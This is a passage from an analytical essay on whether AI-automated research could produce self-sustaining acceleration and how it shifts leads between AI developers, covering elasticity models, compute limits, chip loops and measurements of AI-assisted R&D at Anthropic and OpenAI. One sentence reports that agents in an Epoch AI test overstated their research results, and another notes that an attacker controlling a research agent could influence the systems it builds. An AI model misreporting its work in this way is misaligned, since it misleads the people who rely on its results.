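where ε(Ȧ, A) means the elasticity of Ȧ with respect to A, and so on. If E is greater than 1, a 1% gain in efficiency speeds up further gains by more than 1%, so the percentage growth rate keeps rising even with fixed chips and staff. This is self-sustaining acceleration. In industries from farming to semiconductors, the first term alone has been well below 1, so the loop through AI capability has to make up the difference.

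The value of E also determines what happens to a head start. Suppose two developers follow the same path six months apart. Each starts with an efficiency of 1, at a pace that would triple it in a year, and then follows

dA/dt = ln(3) × A^E

The table gives the leader's efficiency as a multiple of the follower's.

| Years since the leader started | E = 0.5 | E = 1 | E = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.62 | 1.73 | 1.90 |
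| 1 | 1.48 | 1.73 | 2.59 |
| 1.5 | 1.39 | 1.73 | 6.55 |
| 1.75 | 1.35 | 1.73 | 66 |

The follower is six months behind in every cell. When E is below 1, progress slows and those six months matter less and less. When E equals 1, the ratio between leader and follower stays the same. When E is above 1, six months becomes an enormous gap, as with the self-improving technology in Sytsma's two-economy model. With E at 1.5, the equation gives infinite efficiency after 1.8 years, so it would have to stop holding before then.

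### How close the loop is to the threshold

To estimate the strength of the loop, Cunningham and colleagues rearranged the condition into three factors that have to multiply to more than 1:

(return to research) × (research effort gained per unit of capability) × (capability gained from efficiency) > 1

They put the return to research at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. Tripling efficiency adds about seven points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, their measure of capability. For the next tripling to come as quickly, those seven points would have to triple research effort, which is about 15% more effort per point. Two successive Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, differ by one point.

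Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than the Claude model of February 2025, when the measured benefit was not clearly above zero. A fourfold gain over 16 points suggests that each point increases productivity by about 9%. At that rate, seven points would increase research effort 1.9-fold instead of threefold.

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would put the loop further below the threshold. But the benefit per point has probably been rising. If the whole gain came with the last nine points, each of those points was already worth 15%. The threshold also depends on the return to research. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, which is Epoch AI's best guess, and research inputs still triple, the threshold falls to about 7% and the 9% estimate exceeds it. But inputs may now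 be more than tripling each year. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), a note on the same work, calls the calibration "very loose" and doesn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, is more sceptical and estimates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself.

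In Tadepalli's model, acceleration requires two conditions. AI has to become able to do more kinds of research task, or the tasks left to humans will limit the pace of research. Each unit of compute also has to do more work, or a fixed number of AI researchers will be spread over ever more tasks. Tadepalli estimates that doubling research inputs makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely above the factor of two needed. The uncertainty range runs from well below that threshold to well above it. Both conditions held in 49% of 200,000 simulations with different assumptions. Tadepalli doesn't treat this figure as a probability, and the model leaves out the compute needed for experiments and training.

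A feedback loop below the threshold can still enlarge a lead. Suppose one developer always has twice its rival's research inputs and neither copies the other. With a return to research of 1 and no feedback from AI, the leader's methods eventually become twice as efficient as the rival's. With a loop as strong as the 9% estimate implies, they become about five times as efficient, because better methods also provide more research labour. The gap then stops growing, and if the rival could copy the leader, it would probably stop growing much sooner.

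### Shorter leads in months, larger leads in ability

If automated research speeds up algorithmic progress, a six-month lead in methods becomes a larger advantage, while a tenfold lead in compute is worth fewer months. Being six months behind in methods means a 1.7-fold gap in efficiency when efficiency triples every year, and a 5.5-fold gap when it grows thirtyfold a year. The table assumes that training compute grows fourfold a year on both sides.

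| Yearly growth in efficiency | Advantage from a six-month lag in methods | Tenfold compute lead, in months | Both leads together, as a ratio | Both leads together, in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.7-fold | 11.1 | 17 | 13.8 |
| 10-fold | 3.2-fold | 7.5 | 32 | 11.2 |
| 30-fold | 5.5-fold | 5.8 | 55 | 10.0 |
| 100-fold | 10-fold | 4.6 | 100 | 9.2 |

The leader in the bottom row is fewer months ahead than the one in the top row, but its advantage in effective compute is six times as large. The lead has therefore shrunk if what matters is how soon the follower can do what the leader can already do, but it has grown if the two sides' systems compete directly.

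As long as the follower waits six months for each method, the combined lead never falls below six months, however fast progress becomes. Keeping methods secret therefore becomes more valuable as research speeds up. But the wait may shorten, since the follower can use AI to copy as well as to invent. If automation sped up copying as much as discovery, the wait in the thirtyfold case would fall to about two months and the advantage in methods would remain 1.7-fold. A two-month wait may be hard to achieve, because the follower still needs about three months to train a new model.

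The table also assumes that both sides have already sped up. If the leader's efficiency growth jumps from threefold to thirtyfold a year, the follower continues at the old rate for another six months, and the leader's advantage in methods widens from 1.7-fold to 5.5-fold. The gap stops widening once the faster discoveries start reaching the follower. A leader that wanted to make its advantage permanent would have to act within those six months or find a way to stop the copying.

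### Do experiments set the limit?

A laboratory with a million AI researchers may not have enough chips to test their ideas. How much this matters depends on how far careful thought can replace experiments, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, extra researchers can largely make up for having fewer experiments, for example by designing better ones. If σ is below 1, a shortage of experiments eventually limits progress, however many researchers there are.

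Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period, and the laboratories responded by using far more of it per employee. The resulting estimate of σ was 2.58, so compute and labour looked like good substitutes.

In a second version, Whitfill and Wu counted experiments near the size of the best current models instead of raw compute. Frontier models grew so quickly that such an experiment became more expensive even though each calculation became cheaper. Its price rose faster than wages, yet laboratories still devoted a growing share of their spending to compute, as they would if they couldn't use people instead. This version estimated σ at −0.10. The theory doesn't allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero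 would mean that adding researchers achieves nothing without more experiments.

Both results come from the same 27 observations, which don't show which version is right. The second is especially uncertain because Whitfill and Wu assumed that research compute was always a third of training compute, which keeps the number of possible frontier-sized experiments constant. They warn that the estimate could be badly wrong if that share changed.

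The first estimate has also become weaker. In a later comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, Whitfill accepted that better algorithms also make research compute go further, so its effective price had fallen faster than the calculation assumed. Correcting for this, using a rough guess at the rate of algorithmic progress, lowered σ from 2.58 to 0.89 (standard error 0.10). The second estimate didn't change. The evidence now leans slightly towards experiments being a real constraint.

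The main disagreement is about how large a useful experiment has to be. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient, so research could keep speeding up on the same chips. Whitfill and Wu point out that the same improvements also raise the effective size of the frontier model. If experiments have to grow with that model, a laboratory can run no more of them than before. If researchers can learn enough from experiments of a fixed size, the number they can run keeps rising. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) assumes that compute is the main limit, partly to simplify the model, so its forecast doesn't help settle the question.

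The laboratory with more chips benefits whether or not thought can replace experiments. If it can, the laboratory can run more AI researchers, and if not, it can run more experiments. But the lead can grow larger in the first case. With σ below 1, Whitfill and Wu find that algorithms can improve explosively on a fixed number of chips only if human researchers alone could already have set off the explosion, which they consider implausible. A leader limited by experiments might still be well ahead, but its lead would depend on how many times more chips it had than its rivals, and wouldn't compound.

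AI may also speed up only some parts of the work. Suppose training uses two processes that each take half the compute, and AI improves only one. Even if that process no longer needed any compute, the total would only halve. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt". The leader would pull away for a while and then stall, giving the follower time to catch up. In one METR test of making a small training run faster, AI agents' gains levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending, sooner than gains from human work. If that is typical, extra chips produce much less research than Parrack's square-root rule implies.

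### Using the leader's model against it

A follower might be able to skip most of the leader's research by buying access to the leader's models. Suppose a leader builds three generations of models, each of which does much of the research for the next, and sells access to the third. A follower could use that model to develop a fourth-generation model without having paid for the research behind the first three, and could even release it before the leader releases its own. Using models to develop better models would then do little to protect the leader's advantage.

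The leader can respond by keeping its best model for its own researchers. It might sell a weaker version, a model good at only a few tasks, or only the products its best model helps to make. This reduces revenue, which is part of the feedback in Cunningham and colleagues' larger model because it pays for more chips and data. But outside investors finance most of the laboratories' spending, so a leader could probably afford to withhold a model for some time if investors thought the result would be worth it.

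Rationing is a milder option. Research takes a lot of inference, and thousands of copies working around the clock for one customer would be easy to notice and would run on chips the leader controls. Limits on each customer would still allow ordinary use, but a follower could spread its work over many accounts, as distillers already do.

In June 2026, AI researcher Jeremy Howard (quoted in Willison, 2026) complained that Anthropic used its top model for frontier research while planning, in his word, to "sabotage" others who tried. Howard suggested that anyone who wanted to slow self-improvement should do the reverse and let everyone except the leading laboratory use the top model for such research. The frontier would then not advance until someone else caught up. No leader has an obvious reason to accept such a rule unilaterally.

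Some people in China expect access to get worse. *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American models ahead again?") (祁, 2026) argues that American companies are trying to make each follower rely on its own models, compute, data and training methods, and that self-improvement may matter more than the factors people usually discuss. Chinese laboratories are also working on self-improvement. According to CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve*, Z.ai planned to spend about 60% of the net proceeds of a $5 billion fundraising round on its next model and a "fully self-training system". In the same article, Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy said that Chinese researchers get a lot out of scarce hardware, but that the constraints "do still bite".

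The leader's restrictions would not help if someone stole the model's weights, because the follower could then run the model on its own chips, unobserved and without limits. Parrack calls the American lead illusory if China can copy models or methods overnight, and says that laboratories are not on track to protect themselves against a state. Automation may make protection harder, because research agents have access to a laboratory's most sensitive code, data and models. Sarma and colleagues warn that an attacker who took control of such an agent could also influence the AI systems it helps to develop. Secrets may therefore remain at risk even when humans no longer know them.

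A follower that stole the leader's automated researcher would still lack the chips to run as many copies. By Parrack's figures, a leader that does research 1.9 times as fast as the follower would rebuild a lead of about five and a half months in the year after a theft. If the follower stole a new model every six months, the lead would never exceed about three months. A leader in chips can therefore recover from one theft, but it gains little from its faster research if thefts continue.

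### AI that designs and builds chips

So far, AI has improved only software, but it could also improve chips and eventually make them. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a feedback loop for each of the three. The probabilities below are Forethought's rough guesses at whether each loop could keep accelerating by itself after full automation, and they don't account for obstacles such as regulation.

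| Loop | Work that AI takes over | Main delay | Chance of acceleration | Room to increase effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | AI research | Months, to train a model | about 50% | 10^12-fold |
| Chip technology | Research on chips and chipmaking machines | Many months, to adapt factories and make chips | about 65% | 10^6-fold |
| Chip production | Building and running factories, including mining the materials | Years, to build factories | about 80% | 10^5-fold with energy captured on Earth |

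The feedback loops most likely to accelerate are also the slowest. Doubling the number of robots that can build robots and factories roughly doubles what they can build, whereas the ideas needed to improve software get harder to find. But Forethought expects AI labs to automate software research first, because it is entirely virtual and the labs have all the data on their own work.

Better software works on every chip a developer already owns, while a better chip design helps only as factories turn out new chips. Suppose a country's stock of compute would triple in a year, and AI doubles the performance of every chip made during that year. The stock then grows fivefold instead of threefold, so the country ends the year with only about 1.7 times the compute it would otherwise have had. Building new factories takes even longer. If software alone increased effective compute 100-fold a year,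 effective compute would grow a millionfold in the three years a follower might need to build a factory.

Forethought thinks an intelligence explosion based on software alone would most likely happen in the United States, which has most of the chips and most of the leading developers. Power could become concentrated in one country or even one company. If progress also required better chips, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would gain influence through their part in the supply chain. China would be at a disadvantage in both cases as long as it lacked access to that supply chain.

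If progress depended on building factories, power plants and robots, China would have a much better chance of winning. Forethought also names the Gulf states as possible winners, because they can expand industry quickly and have permissive rules. If software progress stalled, a follower could close even a tenfold gap in compute within a few years by building much faster than the leader.

The follower could also use AI to close the gap in chipmaking. Its automated researchers could work on lithography or high-bandwidth memory, the parts of the supply chain that China has most trouble replacing. Automating this work would probably take longer than automating AI research. Forethought notes that much chipmaking knowledge passes from experienced researchers to apprentices who don't work at AI laboratories, so there is less data to train a model on. It also notes that chipmaking researchers have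 to test their ideas in the physical world.

Which country gains may depend on when AI research is automated. The AI Futures Project expects American chips to be decisive if AI research speeds up sharply in 2027 or 2028, but accepts that China would be in a strong position if this happened in the 2030s, when it may be making large numbers of its own chips. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a software explosion runs out after a thousandfold gain, and industry then expands much more slowly. The United States might lead through the first phase and still face a contest over factories that it could lose, unless it had used its early advantage to prevent one.

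## What measurements of AI-assisted research show so far

Until 2026, most of what outsiders knew about how much AI was speeding up AI research was what the laboratories chose to tell them. The most detailed outside investigation so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). For eleven weeks, METR examined Anthropic's internal data on benchmark scores, training compute and AI use, including results from unreleased models. It also interviewed about 15 employees.

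METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Its main estimate, quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, is that scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other methods of analysis give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including all developers' models gives 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

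METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If so, Anthropic would have sped up only about 1.2-fold without AI. METR is confident that training compute did not start growing faster, which rules out the simplest alternative explanation. Chips still matter because the AI systems that help with the research run on them.

Readers can't check most of this, because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that explaining the speed-up would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Anthropic, which was about to sell shares to the public, also had commercial reasons for secrecy. Still, its decision suggests that part of the speed-up comes from methods that a rival could copy.

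### A speed-up that may have come late

The acceleration may have less to do with AI doing research than METR thinks. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* points out that the industry's best scores began rising about twice as fast in the second half of 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models. Nobody credited coding agents with that change, since they weren't good enough yet. Anthropic's models showed a similar change only in late 2025. Each laboratory has doubled its pace once, and Anthropic may simply have benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did.

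If that is right, METR measured one of the world's best-funded laboratories catching up on a method that a competitor had already shown to work. The laboratory would have needed about a year to get the method's full benefit, longer than the six-month lag in the earlier example.

Epoch AI found in April 2026 that progress on three of four measures of capability sped up around the time reasoning models arrived. Progress did not speed up on the fourth, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks that allowed only five attempts and no outside tools. Developers hadn't aimed their reinforcement learning at such tasks.

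A third reading combines a jump with a smaller acceleration. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph with a one-off gain when Anthropic built its larger Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate. This fits the data quite well. METR says that causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025 and that AI's share has grown since. The public data can't show which reading is right, because the readings differ mostly in what they predict for 2027.

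### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

*Perplexity and Intelligence* reports the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed sample of the company's own code, which it keeps out of training. The scores are log-perplexities, so lower is better. Assuming natural logarithms, GPT-3.5's score of 0.99 means that it typically gave the correct next token a probability of e^(−0.99), or 37%. The model that began solving major open problems in mathematics scored about 0.76, which corresponds to a probability of 47%.

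*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the data for METR. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

The ratio is large partly because the earlier progress was slow. In thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, GPT-5.2 scores only slightly better than GPT-4, which was almost three years older. OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens during that time. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so if the company didn't correct for the change, the early progress looks slower than it was.

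More compute is a likely cause of the acceleration at OpenAI, unlike at Anthropic. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of ordinary research at once, with plenty of unused compute. OpenAI similarly credits the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and a smaller part to automation, although AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of the newest models.

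A rough calculation supports this, although nobody knows the floor on loss for OpenAI's code. With the exponent from the scaling law behind the meek-models argument, lowering the loss from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76 takes about 6 times the effective compute if the floor is 0.3, and 19 times if it is 0.5. At twelvefold growth a year, that is 9 to 14 months of normal progress. The flatter curve that Gundlach and colleagues measured for Transformers would require up to two years. OpenAI had nearly three years of progress to catch up on, so help from AI isn't needed to explain the fall in loss.

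The measure also leaves out much of what makes a model capable. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had similar losses but capability scores of 127 and 149, a difference due mostly to reinforcement learning.

Loss could become a good way to compare leaders with followers if more companies published it. So far Microsoft has published its loss on OpenAI's data, where its MAI-2 base model scored 0.819, close to GPT-5.6 Sol. But Microsoft is a long-standing partner of OpenAI and has far more chips than any Chinese laboratory, so its result is little evidence of how followers that lack chips would perform.

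### Busy agents and slower progress

Measures of activity inside the laboratories have risen much faster than measures of results. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in the second quarter of 2026 the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, infers that coding agents at least doubled what a researcher gets done, but others at METR disagree.

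Speeding up one part of a job leaves the rest as slow as before. If coding takes a fraction p of a researcher's time and becomes s times as fast, the whole job becomes

1 / (1 − p + p/s)

times as fast. With p at one half and s at 8, that is only 1.8. Anthropic has met this problem already, since its engineers can't review code as fast as Claude writes it.

Staff opinions are even weaker evidence. In informal polls, Anthropic employees said that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice the figure for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. METR gave these answers very little weight. People answered quickly, and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

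OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, updated in November 2026, estimates how often agents complete real research tasks by themselves. Between March and October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours. Researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, so better models don't necessarily explain the whole increase. Agents succeeded at 79% of jobs that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of jobs that involved writing code for running finished models.

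These results are well below what benchmarks suggest. In METR's tests, Claude Mythos Preview could complete tasks of at least 16 hours about half the time. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from OpenAI's and Google's data that real work is messier than the tests and that the gap between the two is growing.

OpenAI's researchers use agents heavily. By October the median researcher ran the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour agent workdays each day, 11 times as much as in May, and used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. But the Russian report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) notes that the capability of frontier models has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's own version of the Epoch index, about 1.2 times Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. The effects may arrive later,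 because a model released in October depends on research from many months before. The September edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) also warned that overall progress probably wouldn't keep pace with the activity figures.

In the same Russian report, agents had a 29% success rate at building environments for training and evaluation. So AI has not yet replaced the vendors who sell such environments to both leaders and followers.

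OpenAI surveyed researchers on what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answers were 40% of their team's staff or, in a separate question, 30% of its compute. The questions were hypothetical, but the answers suggest that researchers find compute harder to replace than colleagues. This fits the view that experiments limit progress, which favours the side with more chips.

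### When agents work without researchers

In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* reported a controlled test of whether agents can find research ideas as well as carry them out. Models had to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results. Two newer models that already knew about the method did better but still didn't fully solve the task, so knowing what works doesn't make it easy to reproduce.

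In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents two research questions from unpublished work. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the researchers who had worked on the questions rejected both results. Two questions are too few to measure a success rate, but the results show that competent engineering can still produce poor research.

Agents do much better when they can measure their own success. Anthropic regularly asks its models to speed up the code that trains a small model. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The speedup depends on how inefficient the original code is, so the comparison between models is more informative than the 52-fold figure.

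In another Anthropic experiment, agents studied whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The agents recovered 97% of the performance lost through weak supervision, while two human researchers recovered 23% in about a week. The agents designed the experiments, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

Anthropic has also tried to measure research judgement by asking models for a better next step at 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn. A second model, which could see how the session ended, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 64% of the time. When the researcher's choice had been good, it rated the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time. An agent that often notices bad ideas could therefore save a researcher a lot of time but still be a poor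 replacement for one.

These tests are compatible with faster progress inside the laboratories, because people there still supply most of the ideas. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), pretraining researchers credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra, but said they had developed some ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra in conversation with OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August 2026, meaning it could do most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervised. No task in the data ran entirely without people.

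The tests also used older models than those in METR's data, and their budgets were small. The 10% of OpenAI's researchers who use AI most each use at least $23,000 worth a day, so a few thousand dollars would last them only a few hours.

For now, the gain from AI-assisted research comes from good researchers working with good agents and plenty of chips. A follower may well have good researchers, so its disadvantage is in agents and chips.

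### What is known about followers

There appear to be no public measurements of how much AI speeds up research at any Chinese laboratory. DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai have not published figures comparable to OpenAI's on agents' success rates or spending, and METR has not examined them as it examined Anthropic. Z.ai plans to build a self-training system, but the plan does not show how much progress the company has made. Such measurements are also missing for most developers of open models in other countries.

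If Chinese models are about seven months behind, the agents available to Chinese researchers in October 2026 were roughly as good as OpenAI's in March. According to OpenAI, its March agents completed 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks, half the rate of its October agents. The true difference may be smaller, because Chinese models come closest to American ones in programming.

Followers could probably afford the agents. At $2,400 a day for 250 working days, a researcher uses about $600,000 of AI a year, three to six times a junior salary at DeepSeek. A laboratory with 300 researchers would spend $180 million a year, or less if it ran its own models at cost. Getting enough chips is harder. DeepSeek already lacked the chips to serve V4 Pro to most of its customers. Nobody outside these companies knows how many chips they set aside for research agents.

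It is also unclear how much the leaders' release practices hold followers back. METR's data included three models that Anthropic trained between July and October but did not release. By dprkay's reading, two of them scored only 1.6 to 1.7 points above public models of the same date, or about three weeks of progress at Anthropic's recent pace. The third was probably further ahead. The only figure for how much such models help research is the doubling in the staff polls, which METR considered very weak evidence.

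Another approach is to see whether the gap between released models has widened as it should have. Suppose the leader sped up in October 2025 and a follower seven months behind kept its old pace. For the first seven months the lag stays the same, because the follower is still covering ground that the leader crossed before speeding up. After t months, with the leader moving s times as fast as before, the lag is

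t − (t − 7)/s

| Leader's new pace, compared with the old | Lag after one year | Lag after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times (OpenAI's index) | 7.8 months | 9.8 months |
| 1.4 times (METR, all developers) | 8.4 months | 11.9 months |
| 1.9 times (METR, Anthropic only) | 9.4 months | 15.1 months |

Most estimates from the second half of 2026 put the lag at four to seven months, with a few signs of widening in November. This tentatively suggests that followers have sped up too, but they could equally have done so by distilling faster-improving models or by automating their own research. The measurements are too imprecise to rule out the cases in the first two rows, and they exclude unreleased models. The three cases should be easier to tell apart by late 2027.

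### Forecasters and their critics

On 10 November 2026, five days after METR published its assessment, the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts earlier in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All its authors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down a lot. Before the update, the author who expected it soonest gave a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. The authors also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The forecasting group Sentinel moved its forecast for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028.

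These changes add little independent evidence. The AI Futures Project changed its forecast mainly because of an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory, so the forecast shares that estimate's weaknesses. If nostalgebraist is right about the cause, the case for such a large change is much weaker. However, METR saw non-public data and found no clear sign that algorithms, compute or data would stop progress in the next 12 months. METR was not confident of this, because its view of the possible limits had changed several times during the investigation.

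The forecasts are also more informative about when the leader will automate research than about how far behind a follower will be. An early date would still favour the United States, because it leads in chips.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on people and organisations than on AI's capabilities. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take automated AI research seriously, but don't assume it ends in superintelligence. They also see a "growing chasm" between what AI can do on tasks with easily checked results and what it can do on open-ended work. The tests by Epoch AI and by Kirgis and colleagues fit that description well.

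Their argument is strongest for the wider economy. If hospitals, factories and ministries take years to reorganise around a new model, a follower seven months behind has time to get an equivalent one, and the country that adapts its institutions sooner may benefit more. An AI laboratory has fewer obstacles because it can change its procedures in weeks and its staff already want to use the agents. A leader might therefore pull far ahead in research while the rest of its economy hardly changes.
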